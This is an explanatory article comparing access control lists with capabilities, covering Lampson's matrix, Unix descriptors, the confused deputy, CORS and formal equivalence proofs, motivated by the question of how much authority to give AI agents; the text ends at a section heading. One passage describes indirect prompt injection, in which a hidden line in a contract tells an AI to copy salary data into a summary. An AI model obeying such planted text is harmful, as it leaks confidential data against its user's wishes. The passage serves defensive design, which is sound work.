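# Capabilities and access control lists as ways to give AI agents authority

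## What are access control lists and capabilities?

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides whether a program may carry out an operation, such as reading a file or opening a network connection. Two designs for it date from the mid-1960s. An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and records which identities may use it, and how. A capability is a reference to one resource that a program holds but cannot forge, and holding it is enough to use the resource in a stated way. Every mainstream operating system, including Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS and Android, follows the ACL model, according to Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017). The choice between the two designs has come up again with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools, because someone has to decide what an agent may access while it works for a person.

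In AI research, a model's capabilities are what it can do, but here the word "capability" refers to a permission. Linux also uses the name for a different feature, which splits the powers of the superuser (the all-powerful administrator account) into separate units. Heiser (2025) points out in the lecture slides *Object Capabilities* that this feature limits which system calls a process may make but does not control which particular objects it may reach.

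### The access matrix

A subject is anything that acts on resources, such as a user, a running program (a process), an object inside a program or an agent. A resource is anything whose use the system controls, such as a file, a printer or another process. A principal is the identity under which the system judges a request, usually a user account. Subjects and principals often don't correspond one to one. If Alice starts a word processor and a game on an ordinary desktop computer, the two running programs are separate subjects, but both run under a single principal, Alice's account.

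Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, related subjects to resources in a table, the access matrix. It has one row per subject and one column per resource, and each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on the resource. A small invented matrix might look like this:

| | contract-a | contract-b | summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, write | read | read, write |
| Bob | read | | read |
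| Backup program | read | read | read |

Real systems do not store the whole table, because it would be huge, mostly empty, and constantly changing. They store only the filled cells. If a system groups these by column, each resource gets an ACL. The ACL of contract-a is "Alice: read, write; Bob: read; backup program: read", and it stays with contract-a. If the system groups them by row, each subject gets a capability list, or C-list. Bob's is "contract-a: read; summary: read", and it stays with Bob.

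Lampson considered rows for practical reasons. They keep the active subject's rights close at hand and make it easy to list everything that a subject can reach. Columns came from a more general idea, in which the owner of a resource supplies a small procedure that takes the requester's identity and returns whether access is allowed. A list of identities and permissions is the simple version of that procedure. Whether the two designs are equivalent is disputed, though they appear to store the same facts in different arrangements.

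Both designs are older than the matrix. Multics, a time-sharing operating system, had ACLs in its file system in 1965, and its predecessor CTSS already controlled access by the name a user gave at login. The term "capability" comes from Dennis and Van Horn, two MIT researchers, whose *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* appeared in 1966. Their problem was how to let many people's computations share one machine without interfering with each other. Each computation ran inside what they called a sphere of protection, which a C-list defined. Every capability in the list pointed to one object and gave the permitted actions; for a segment of memory these were reading, writing, executing, or certain combinations of them. A program used a capability by giving its position in the list. (Their "principal" was whoever paid for the computer's resources, which is not what the word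 means today.)

### One file, reached in two ways

Unix and its descendants have something close to both access control lists and capabilities, so a single file access is enough to compare them. Suppose Alice runs a program that needs to read the file contract-a.

A program usually has the file's name, which it passes to `open()` with a flag for reading. The kernel, the core of the operating system, follows the name through the directories to the file. It then compares the process's account with the file's owner and group, and checks the corresponding permission bits, which Heiser describes as a compressed ACL. With a full ACL, the kernel instead goes down an ordered list of identities and permissions until an entry grants or denies the request, and refuses if none does. If the check succeeds, the kernel adds an entry to the process's table of open files and returns the entry's position,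 a small whole number called a file descriptor, according to the Linux manual page *open(2)*. The program uses this number for all further reading and writing.

The program's call contained a name and an operation but did not specify whose permission should apply, because the kernel took that from the account.

In the other case, the program receives a descriptor for a file that another program has already opened, so it never calls `open()` itself. A parent process can leave the descriptor open for its child, or one process can send it to another over a local socket. The receiving program calls `read()` with the descriptor's number, and the kernel finds the entry, sees that it allows reading, and returns the data without checking the account. Heiser writes the two checks as short functions. The ACL check takes the subject, the operation and the list as inputs, while the capability check takes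 the operation and the capability but not the subject. A second difference is that the descriptor still refers to the original file if someone later deletes the name contract-a or puts another file under it.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) makes the comparison with two everyday commands. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two strings to the copying program `cp`, which must open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any file names, `cp` must be able to read and write everything the user can. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect. Here the shell, the program that interprets the command line, opens both files first and then starts `cat` with two file descriptors, which are all it needs for the job.

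Even when the shell gives `cat` only the open files it needs, `cat` still runs under the user's account on Unix and could call `open()` on any other file the user can access. Unix lets the shell pass programs files that are already open, but doesn't require it. Miller and Shapiro argue that a capability system differs from current systems mostly by not letting programs open files by name with the user's authority.

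File descriptors are also slightly imperfect capabilities. Miller, Yee and Shapiro note in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that an ACL controls the socket through which processes pass descriptors to each other, so who can receive one still depends on accounts. Capsicum Linux (2015), a blog about bringing stricter descriptors to Linux, points out that `fchmod()` can change a file's permissions even through a read-only descriptor.

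### Designation, ambient authority and forgery

Designating a resource means identifying it, and authority, in this literature, means the ability to access it. A file name only designates a file, while a descriptor, like any capability, also conveys authority over what it designates.

Habitat Chronicles illustrates the difference with a word processor. On a current system, Alice picks a document in a dialog box, and the operating system gives the word processor the document's name as a string. The word processor then passes a string back to open the file, but nothing forces it to pass back the same one. In the capability version, the word processor starts with no access to any file, device or network. Alice picks the document in the same dialog box, which belongs to the operating system, and the system gives the word processor an open handle to that document. Her click both identifies the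 file and grants access to it. She doesn't have to answer an extra security question, and the worst the word processor can do is damage that one document.

Ambient authority is authority that a program uses without choosing which right it is exercising. `open()` is the standard example, since the caller presents no credential and the request either succeeds or fails. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world with doors and no keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) add the examples of firewalls that admit traffic based on its source address and cookies that a browser attaches automatically when it visits a site. Ambient authority does the most damage in a program that works for two parties, such as a compiler that a customer induced to overwrite its operator's billing records.

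None of this would help if programs could make capabilities up. Unforgeability means that a program cannot, by itself, produce a capability to a resource that it has no access to. File names fail this test, since anyone can type any string. Pointers in the language C++ fail it too, because a programmer can turn an arbitrary integer into a pointer, while a reference in Java passes. Heiser lists three ways of getting the property in an operating system:

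- The hardware can mark each capability in memory with an extra bit and clear the bit whenever a program alters the contents.
- The system can attach a signature, which no longer matches after tampering.
- The kernel can keep the capabilities in its own memory and let programs refer to them by number, as Unix does with descriptors. A program is free to write down the number 7, but the number has no effect unless the kernel has put something in position 7.

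The holder of a capability can also pass on only part of its authority, which is called attenuation. Read access and write access to the same file are separate capabilities, so a program with both can give another program only read access. Attenuation can also use a small intermediary object that provides limited access to the resource. Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, treats read-only access to a file as full access to a different object, which answers queries about the file but has no operation for changing it.

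### How a program comes to hold an object capability

In an object capability system the capabilities are the ordinary references by which objects in a program refer to each other. One object uses another by sending it a message along such a reference. Miller lists every way in which an object B can come to hold a reference to an object C:

1. Initial conditions: B already refers to C at the moment when the analysis begins.
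2. Creation, or in Miller's word "parenthood": B creates C, and at that moment B has the only reference to it.
3. Endowment: an object A, which already refers to C, creates B and puts the reference into B's starting state.
4. Introduction: an object A, which refers to both B and C, sends B a message that includes its reference to C.

Habitat Chronicles lists only three ways to get a capability, because it leaves out initial conditions. The shell uses endowment when it starts `cat` with two open files, and the dialog box uses introduction when it gives a running word processor a handle.

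If the list of four is complete, B cannot get to C by guessing its name, looking it up in a directory open to everyone, or running under the right account. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The list is complete only if a language prevents objects from interacting outside the reference graph, and most programming languages, as they stand, do not. Java references are unforgeable, for example, but Java also has static variables, which any number of objects can read and change without holding references to one another.

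### An agent with two contracts to read

A language model by itself only produces text. A tool-using agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness gives the model descriptions of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that sends an email. The model writes a tool call with the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and this repeats until the model stops proposing calls. The harness therefore opens the files, as a normal process running under some account. Agents are vulnerable because the user's request and the contents of those files both reach the model as text. An attacker can put instructions into a web page, an email or a document, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker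 never communicates with the model directly.

Suppose an employee wants an agent to compare two supplier contracts and write a summary. The agent runs under the employee's account, which can read 40,000 files on the company's server, but the task only requires reading two files and writing one.

Under ACLs, a harness running with the employee's account can open any of the 40,000 files, though it needs to read only two, and it can write wherever the employee can. Suppose one supplier has hidden a line in its contract telling any AI system to copy the company's salary list into the summary. If the model follows that instruction and proposes to read the salary file, the harness calls `open()`, the kernel checks the account against the file's ACL, and the call succeeds. This is correct under the ACL, because the employee is allowed to read that file.

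An administrator could use ACLs to keep the agent away from the salaries by creating a separate account just for it and adding that account only to the ACLs of the three files. But as Miller and colleagues observe, usually only an administrator can create a new principal, and somebody would have to edit the lists again for the next task.

With capabilities, the employee picks the files in a dialog box, and the harness starts with three references: one to read each of the two contracts and one to write the summary. The model can still write down the name of the salary file, but the harness has no operation that turns a name into an open file. This works only if the harness has no other authority. If it starts with three descriptors on an ordinary Unix system, under the employee's account, it can still open any file that account can, just as `cat` can.

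The hidden line could still do harm within the three files by leading the model to misstate a price, or to copy one supplier's confidential terms into a summary that the other supplier will see. The example is also easy because the employee knew at the start which files the task needed. An employee who asks the model to find every contract that expires this year may not be able to list the files in advance.

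## Are the two models equivalent?

### The case for equivalence

Each ACL is a column of the access matrix, and each C-list is a row. The full set of either contains every filled cell, so a system can derive all the C-lists from the ACLs, or the reverse. Either form can express any set of permissions, and a question like "may Bob read contract-a?" has the same answer in both. On this view, the two differ only in how they arrange the same information, like a phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number.

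The argument also holds for simple changes in permissions. Whenever somebody adds an entry to an ACL, a matching entry can go into a C-list, and the two still agree. Many computer scientists have found this convincing. Miller and colleagues call it the Equivalence Myth, and the security researcher David Wagner told them on the record that he had roughly believed it until one of them talked him out of it.

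### Update rules and the direction of references

Miller and colleagues accept that the matrix is general enough to describe both designs. But they object that a security mechanism also includes rules about who may change which permission, and teachers usually present the matrix without these rules. Two systems can start with identical matrices and later differ because only one lets Alice give Bob access.

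How hard an access control scheme is to analyze can depend heavily on its rules for changing the stored data. Tripunitara and Li, in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* (2007), point out that two older schemes, Graham–Denning and Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman (HRU), both store an access matrix. For either one, an analyst can ask the safety question, which is whether a given subject could ever obtain a given right over a given resource. In Graham–Denning, rights move only in a few fixed ways, and an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time. In HRU, a designer may write arbitrary commands for editing the matrix, and no algorithm can answer the question in every case, because such commands can imitate any Turing machine.

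The matrix also omits the direction of references. An ACL sits with a resource and refers to subjects, while a capability sits with a subject and refers to a resource. This difference matters in a running system. Because the references in an ACL point to subjects, a subject needs some other way to say which resource it means, so ACL systems have a shared set of names, such as file paths. The ACLs also need names for subjects, and whoever edits them has to know which subjects currently exist. This is manageable for employees but not for processes that start and stop every few seconds, and Miller and colleagues think this is why ACL systems group processes together under accounts.

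### Four models and seven properties

Part of the trouble is that "capability" has meant several things. Miller and colleagues separate four models:

- ACLs as columns, which is roughly what people commonly understand by an ACL system.
- Capabilities as rows, the C-list of the textbook matrix. This model gives each subject a list but leaves open much of how a program uses an entry or passes it on.
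- Capabilities as keys. A subject carries keys, chooses one to try in a lock, and can copy any of them for anybody. SPKI, a system of signed certificates, works much like this: each certificate states a resource and a kind of access, and its holder may give a copy to anyone.
- Object capabilities, where a capability is an object reference and the things that hold references are the same kind of thing as the things they refer to.

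They then compare the models on seven properties. "Unspecified" in the table means that the usual description of the model doesn't settle the matter.

| Property | ACLs as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | no (impossible) | unspecified (possible) | no | yes |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
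| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| D. No ambient authority | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Composability of authorities | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The names are rather abstract, so here is an example of each, mostly using Alice, Bob and the two contracts:

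- A: Any program can write down the path of the salary file, whether or not it may read the file. In a system with property A, a program cannot refer to the file at all unless it can also use it.
- B: Alice opens contract-a in one window and contract-b in another, and each running copy of the word processor can reach only its own contract. Creating a special account for the word processor would not achieve this, because both copies would share the account.
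- C: Alice wants Bob to be able to read contract-b. Under ACLs she needs the power to edit that contract's list, which would usually also let her delete the backup program's entry. Under capabilities she passes on something from her own list and needs no say over anyone else's access.
- D: Alice may read contract-a for two reasons, as its owner and as a member of an audit team. A program that calls `open()` for her has no way to indicate which of these it is relying on, whereas a program with two keys has to pick one.
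- E: Alice sets up a small service that reports how often a word occurs in contract-b. Bob uses the service as a resource, and the service is itself a subject that uses the contract.
- F: Alice can hand Bob her reference to contract-b only if she already has a reference to Bob. With a door key there is no such condition.
- G: Alice saves a new file, and the system can control access to that particular file. The superuser flags that Linux calls capabilities lack this property. They form a fixed set, and one of them, CAP_CHOWN, lets its holder change the ownership of any file on the machine.

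Property A implies property D. Every request has to designate a resource, so if designating a resource always brings the authority to use it, every request also selects the authority it uses. D does not imply A. For example, someone can deliberately choose a key and still point at a door that it doesn't open. Properties B and G are both necessary, but not sufficient, for giving each running program only the authority its job requires. Miller and colleagues use E to explain how someone can withdraw access and F to explain how a system can confine a program.

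In the bracketed remarks, Miller and colleagues call only property A impossible for an ACL system. For B and C, they report what they had seen. They knew of no ACL implementation in which each process was a separate subject, and in every ACL system they knew of, the power to edit permissions came with the resource. They say that the matrix itself neither requires nor rules out B or C.

Miller still used this classification in 2026. Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, asked a mailing list how to sort the designs, because his working group was writing a specification for delegating permissions to AI agents. Miller answered with the same four models and said he would add Karp's "split capabilities". He also distinguished the model from what it is built in, which could be an operating system, hardware, a programming language or cryptographic certificates.

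### Could a better ACL system close the gap?

If ACL systems lack B and C only in practice, someone could build one that has them. It would give every process its own principal and let programs edit the lists as they ran.

Lampson had described much of this in 1971. His subjects, which he called domains, could be individual processes. In one of his idealized systems every message arrived with a number identifying the sending process, and since the system supplied the number, the sender could not fake it. He also gave rules for changing the matrix, though Miller and colleagues observe that hardly anyone remembers them:

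- A subject with "owner" access to a resource can add any right over that resource to any subject's cell.
- A subject whose right has a "copy flag" can copy that right into another subject's cell, and can decide whether the copy has the flag too.
- A subject with "control" over another subject can remove rights from that subject's row.

Lampson considered it unresolved whether an owner should be able to take away another subject's rights. He offered an optional rule that allowed this unless the subject's access was marked "protected".

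The copy flag provides most of property C. It lets Alice pass on her right to read contract-b without giving her any power over the rest of that contract's list. Lampson's domains also count as objects, so a subject can be a resource, which partly provides property E. Lampson noticed that the owner and copy rules cannot prevent a program from cooperating with an independent third party, "for example, from cheating on a test", so he required the giver to hold a further right, "augment", over the recipient. This requirement amounts to property F, which Miller and colleagues defined 32 years later.

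Property D separates the two models less clearly than the table suggests. The ACLs that Lampson described contain the values of "access keys", which are unforgeable tokens issued by the system, and a request succeeds if its key matches an entry. A program with two such keys could choose which to use, so its authority would not be ambient. Since Miller and colleagues defined their ACL model by common understanding, their "no" is accurate for the systems people built. But it does not hold for every possible ACL, because a list of permitted keys would still be a list attached to a resource.

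Suppose that, in the example of the agent with two supplier contracts, a small launcher program starts the harness as a new principal, process 6389, and adds that number to the ACLs of the three files the task needs. If the hidden line leads the model to propose opening the salary file, the system refuses because 6389 is not on that file's ACL. When the task ends, the launcher deletes its three entries. Against this attack, the ACLs protect the salaries as well as three capabilities would.

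This arrangement is more awkward, though. The launcher needs permission to edit all three lists, or something like Lampson's copy flag, and an employee who may only read a contract normally has neither. If the harness starts a helper to read just one contract, somebody has to edit a list again. The lists also fill up with numbers that mean nothing to a human administrator, while Miller and colleagues say the appeal of ACLs depends on administrators being able to list subjects they know and can reason about. Lampson himself wrote that unique names "may not be very convenient" to remember, and expected access to go with a person, a group or perhaps a program.

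Even then, the system lacks property A. Process 6389 still requests files by name, and it can name any file, including those it may not open. A designer could give each process a private directory containing only the resources it may use, and make it impossible to refer to anything else. But that directory would be a C-list, and the ACLs behind it would be redundant. An ACL system can therefore acquire property A only by becoming a capability system, which supports the word "impossible" in the table.

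### An objection from the other side

In *Do capabilities work?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Leichter (2015) complained that Miller and colleagues did not test the two models equally. According to Leichter, they answered claims that capabilities could not do something by constructing a way to do it, but never considered what ACL supporters might construct. As an example, Leichter recalled that the VMS operating system combined a file's own ACL with lists that applied to the process, the group and the whole system.

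Leichter also gave a counterexample, the policy that only people who work in Area 51 may use file F. An ACL can store this condition as a test and run it whenever someone tries to open the file, so a person who transferred out yesterday fails today. Leichter argued that a capability system would have to find everyone who passes the test, give each of them a capability, and then add and remove capabilities as the staff changed.

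Laurie (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied that nobody would build it that way. A single program, a "powerbox", would hold the capabilities and check the staff list for each request. If the policy required a check on every read and write, a proxy in front of the file could do it. Leichter had already considered something similar and said it would be "pretty much equivalent to using ACL's". Laurie more or less agreed, and was not surprised that a policy defined as an ACL ended up looking like one.

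The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. A capability system can enforce a rule about identities if an intermediary program checks them, and an ACL system can give each process narrow permissions if a launcher keeps editing the lists. Both approaches depend on the extra program being correct. Leichter is right that the 2003 paper judges capabilities by what someone could build and ACLs mostly by what vendors had shipped. His criticism applies to B, C and D, but not to A, which is about the direction in which the references point.

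### What the formal comparisons proved

Theorists compare access control systems by simulation. System T simulates system S if T can take the place of S. The results depend heavily on what T must be able to do to count as a replacement.

Chander, Dean and Mitchell proposed one definition in *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control* (2001). Kissel, in *Access Controls and Trust Management*, a set of course slides, reconstructs their two basic models. An ACL system stores a map A from each pair of a resource o and a right r to a set of subjects, and subject s has access if s ∈ A(o, r). A capability system stores a map C from each subject to a set of such pairs, and s has access if (o, r) ∈ C(s). Both have four actions, which match one for one:

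| ACL action | Capability action |
|---|---|
| Create | Create |
| Delete | Delete |
| Allow(s, o, r) | Grant(s, o, r) |
| Revoke(s, o, r) | Revoke(s, o, r) |

To simulate S here, T must give the same answer as S to every access request that S can receive. *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* (Garrison and Lee, 2015) explains that the method for imitating an action must also be fixed in advance. It cannot depend on the current state, for example by running one command for each existing user. A strong simulation uses exactly one action in T for each action in S, while a weak simulation allows several, up to a constant limit.

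By this standard, ACLs and capabilities-as-rows strongly simulate each other. If both systems start from the same matrix, Allow adds Bob to a column and Grant adds the same cell to Bob's row, so they still agree after any sequence of steps. The theorem is correct, and it makes the original equivalence argument precise for systems that change. However, in Kissel's version neither Allow nor Grant has an input for who performs the action. The proof assumes that both systems allow equivalent edits, which is the point Miller and colleagues dispute.

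Chander and colleagues also modeled capabilities as unforgeable bit strings. Miller and colleagues classify these as keys, because a subject could pass them to anyone, and note that the comparison leaves out object capabilities.

The same framework did separate ACLs from trust management, a design in which each request carries credentials that together prove it should be allowed. Suppose 500 people have access through a chain of delegations that starts with one statement by Alice. If Alice withdraws the statement, all 500 lose access in a single action. An ACL system would need 500 deletions, and more for a larger group, so no fixed number of ACL actions is always enough to match that one withdrawal.

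Tripunitara and Li doubt that counting steps is a fair test. When an administrator gives someone a role in a role-based system, that person gains all of the role's permissions at once, whereas a matrix needs an edit for each permission. But the matrix is faster to check, since the answer is in one cell, so the work has only moved from checking to updating. Removing all limits on simulation is no better, because nearly every model then comes out equal to every other. They show that without limits, a very simple scheme in which only a file's owner can grant access is as expressive as role-based access control. Earlier work had found role-based access control to be as expressive as a scheme whose safety question is undecidable.

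They ask instead for a simulation that preserves security properties. In their theory a scheme consists of states, queries that are true or false in each state, and rules for moving between states. A mapping from scheme S to scheme T is a state-matching reduction if two conditions hold:

1. For every state that S can reach, T can reach a state that gives the same answers to all the corresponding queries.
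2. For every state that T can reach, S can reach a state that gives the same answers.

The second condition prevents T from reaching a situation that S could never reach, such as Bob reading the salaries. Tripunitara and Li prove that a mapping preserves every answer about what can ever happen, or must always hold, exactly when it is a state-matching reduction. These include answers about logical combinations of queries. A weaker mapping, which they call a reduction, may use a different matching state for each query, and it preserves answers only for single queries.

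They show that neither HRU nor a fairly simple trust-management scheme called RT[ ] is as expressive as the other. The proof that HRU cannot stand in for RT[ ] starts with an empty role and n queries of the form "does this role have no members other than person i?" All n are true of an empty role. Adding person 1 makes all but one of them false in a single step, and RT[ ] has no state in which some are false but two or more are still true. An HRU command can change only a limited number of answers at a time, so with a large enough n the matrix must pass through such a state. RT[ ] cannot stand in for HRU either, because an algorithm can decide safety efficiently in RT[ ] but not in HRU.

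None of the paper's four comparisons is between ACLs and capabilities, but its test is easy to apply to them. Suppose Alice has a capability to contract-b, and no chain of references links her, or anyone else who can reach the contract, to Bob. In an object capability system, Bob cannot read the contract now or in any state the system can reach by passing references. If someone copies the same matrix into an ACL system where owners may add anyone, Bob can read the contract after one edit. Turning rows into columns is therefore not a state-matching reduction, even though the two systems agree on every cell at the start. This particular mismatch comes from the update rules, not the choice between rows and columns, because it disappears if the ACL system adopts Lampson's "augment" rule, which blocks the edit.

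Claims of equivalence in this literature are hard to compare. Garrison and Lee found that definitions of simulation vary so widely that published results appear to contradict each other. Chander and colleagues are strict about how one system imitates another's commands but fairly relaxed about what the states must have in common. Tripunitara and Li compare states on more kinds of query but don't limit the number of steps used to imitate a command. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) proves that access control and object capabilities are "fundamentally different", but the proof concerns the paper's own formal models.

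ACLs and capabilities are equivalent as records of who may do what at a given moment, and they remain so as long as the same parties can make the same edits to both. They differ as ways for a program to make a request, because under ACLs the name of a resource never carries the authority to use it. Most of the other differences come from how people have built ACL systems, and a designer willing to accept lists that change very often could remove many of them.

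## Do capabilities stop a trusted program from being tricked?

ACLs separate names from authority, which matters most for programs that act for more than one party. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

### The compiler at Tymshare

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

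1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it, and could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so the compiler also wrote to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.
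4. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The system saw the license and agreed, and debugging output replaced the billing records.

None of the obvious fixes works well. The compiler could reject output file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting all names in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to files in it, and that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. Rejecting only (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and more might be added. The output code was correct until the license gave the compiler a second source of authority. After that it was wrong, because the compiler had no way to indicate whether a request relied on the license or on the customer's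 permissions.

Tymshare then added a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler specify that it was opening a file on the customer's authority, so the request for (SYSX)BILL would fail. This stopped the attack, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and resources other than files also needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

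With capabilities, step 2 changes. The compiler gets a capability to write the statistics file but no license for the rest of SYSX. A customer who runs it passes in a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the customer's, and it never handles a file name. The customer can't destroy the billing records by typing the name (SYSX)BILL, because they would have to pass a capability to that file and they don't have one.

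The statistics file is a harder test because the compiler can write to it. But a customer still can't send debugging output there, because the compiler writes that output only to the file the customer's capability points to, and the customer has no capability to (SYSX)STAT.

People still propose the repairs that failed at Tymshare. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread, Karp complained that many people working on AI agent safety treat the problem as a bug in the deputy that better input checks would fix. A deputy that checks requests against the requester's permissions has to know those permissions, which Karp noted can violate company policy or even medical privacy law. Karp's own definition is "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

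### When three parties are involved

Close (2009) argues in *ACLs Don't* that the ACL model cannot make correct access decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for those decisions is lost from one message to the next. At Tymshare, the correct decision depended on the customer having chosen the file name, but the compiler's request to the operating system did not record this.

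One of Close's examples is cross-site request forgery. Suppose Alice logs in to her stockbroker's website, which gives her browser a cookie. When Close wrote, browsers attached such a cookie to every later request to the same site. Alice then visits an attacker's page, where a script submits a form ordering the broker to sell all her shares. The browser adds the cookie, so the broker receives what looks like a valid request from Alice. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an undated essay, compares the browser to the compiler. The browser works for the user, whose cookies it holds, and for every site whose pages it displays, and a request does not show which of them wanted it.

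The most popular defense at the time was to put an unguessable secret in the site's own forms and reject requests without it. The attacker knows the broker's address but not the secret. According to the essay, this already moves the site away from ambient authority, because the secret carries the permission and a page has to supply it explicitly.

The argument became heated in 2009, when a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium was designing cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a set of rules for web pages that send requests to other sites. Under CORS, the browser labels each request with the site that the page came from, its origin. Close (2009) gave the group a counterexample with a photo site, a printing site and a storage site that both of them use:

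1. The photo site asks the printing site to start a print job.
2. The printing site should reply with the address of a new file on the storage site, to which it has given the photo site write access. Instead it replies with the address of photo 456, which belongs to the photo site.
3. The photo site asks the storage site to copy photo 123 to the address it received.
4. The storage site checks the origin, finds that the photo site may write to photo 456, and overwrites it.

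Every origin label in this exchange is accurate. Miller (2009) concluded that CORS only postponed the confused deputy by one level.

Close's opponents did not accept that the access model was at fault. Ian Hickson replied that the photo site had trusted hostile input. He then suggested that each site should keep its automatically named files in a separate part of the storage site, so that the photo site could reject any address outside the printing site's part (Hickson, 2009). This would stop the attack, but checks of this kind were unsatisfactory at Tymshare because each client has to know where the other party's files should be. If addresses contained unguessable secrets and the storage site ignored origins, the photo site would not need this check, because the printing site would not know the secret address of photo 456.

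Stachowiak, who worked at Apple, thought the example was needlessly complicated. The printing site could ask for permission to read the photo, and then nobody would write to an address that someone else had chosen. Stachowiak also thought origin checks could help set up capability-like schemes, because two sites could use them to hand out a first secret token without arranging one beforehand.

Other objections were practical. Miller complained that origin labels made attacks rarer without giving developers a clear line between safe and unsafe patterns, and Barth (2009) replied that rarer attacks were progress. In December, Stachowiak (2009) pointed out that the web already depended on cookies and origins, and that nobody had a practical replacement for staying logged in. Even Miller and Close's proposed protocol relied on cookies at some point. Stachowiak attributed much of the disagreement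 to design philosophy. Miller knew of no paper that answered the capability side's analysis of confused deputies. None of these objections shows that an origin check can recover the missing information.

Some identity-based systems keep part of it, though. In the 2000s, Java and Microsoft's .NET could check the chain of function calls in progress and allow a sensitive operation only if all the code in the chain had permission. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) point out in *Beyond stack inspection* that this method misses code that has already finished, even though that code may have influenced what happens next. Abadi, in *Access Control Based on Execution History*, proposed taking such earlier code into account too. Close's claim is convincing for systems that judge a request by its immediate sender, but it is less clear for systems that also track who was involved earlier.

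### A formal model of the two systems

Rajani and colleagues examined the problem in a very small programming language they call a region calculus. Its memory consists of references, and each reference r has an owner, the principal O(r). The capability R(r) allows reading r, and W(r) allows writing to it. The expression !R(r) stands for the current contents of r. Principals form a lattice, ordered from less to more powerful.

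A program is a sequence of commands, such as assignments, conditionals and loops. Each command runs in a region ρ, which limits its authority. The policy allows code in region ρ to write to r only if ρ ≥ O(r). It does not restrict reading, so any command can read through any read capability it has.

The calculus has two sets of execution rules, or semantics, which enforce this policy at different times:

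- The access control semantics checks each write. A region can hold any W(r), but an assignment to r succeeds only if ρ ≥ O(r).
- The capability semantics checks each value that an expression produces. If the value is W(r) and ρ ≥ O(r) does not hold, the program stops. Writes need no further check, because a region can never obtain a write capability that it may not use.

The capability semantics is an idealized form of property A, "no designation without authority". Checking every value would add a lot of overhead in practice, but Firefox does something similar when it filters references that pass between websites.

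Neither semantics lets a region write where the policy forbids it. Rajani and colleagues prove that access control allows every run that the capability semantics allows, because each write in such a run has already passed the same test at an earlier point. Access control also allows some runs that the capability semantics stops. One example is the program W(r1) := W(r2), run in a region that may write to r1 but not to r2. The program stores a write capability for r2 in r1 and does not write to r2. Access control lets it finish, but the capability semantics stops it when it evaluates W(r2).

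The two systems therefore differ in what a program may hold and pass on. This is consistent with the equivalence that Chander and colleagues proved, because neither of their capability models has property A.

### What counts as an attack

To define a confused deputy attack, Rajani and colleagues leave a hole in the program for the attacker's code, which runs with the attacker's own authority. They also fix a set of references that the attacker wants to change. A program is free of attacks, from a given starting memory, if for any code the attacker inserts, each of these references satisfies at least one of two conditions when the program ends:

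1. The attacker has no control: the reference would have the same final value whatever code the attacker had inserted.
2. The attacker needs no help: some code running with only the attacker's authority could have put that value there directly.

In a simplified version of the compiler, the attacker puts a source program into the reference src and a write capability into the reference out. The compiler, which has the highest authority, then runs !R(out) := compile(!R(src)). Under access control, the attacker can put W(bill) into out without being allowed to write to bill. The compiler then overwrites the billing records, and both conditions fail. Under the capability semantics, the attacker's code stops when it evaluates W(bill). The attacker can pass only references it could already write to, and these satisfy the second condition.

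Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation, because the deputy gets the reference from the attacker. Capabilities do not prevent implicit designation, in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

In the simplest case, a deputy runs W(r) := !R(r′), which copies the value in r′ into r. The attacker may write to r′ but not to r. Whether the attacker puts 41 or 42 into r′, the deputy copies that number into r. The attacker therefore controls what r contains without being able to write to it directly, so both conditions fail. The capability semantics still allow every step, because the deputy is entitled to W(r). SQL injection is a comparable real attack, in which a web server passes an attacker's text to a database that the attacker can't reach directly.

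The attacker's data can also determine which branch the deputy takes. If the attacker controls a yes-or-no value that determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42 to r, the attacker chooses the result without supplying either number. In a third case, a location the attacker can write to already contains a powerful reference when the program starts. The deputy follows that reference and writes a value the attacker chose.

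By Karp's definition, the copying example doesn't involve a confused deputy, because the deputy's own code designated r, but the owner of r still ends up with the wrong value. The older claim that property A rules out confused deputies can still hold if it covers only resources that someone other than the deputy designates.

### Restricting the deputy, or tracking influence

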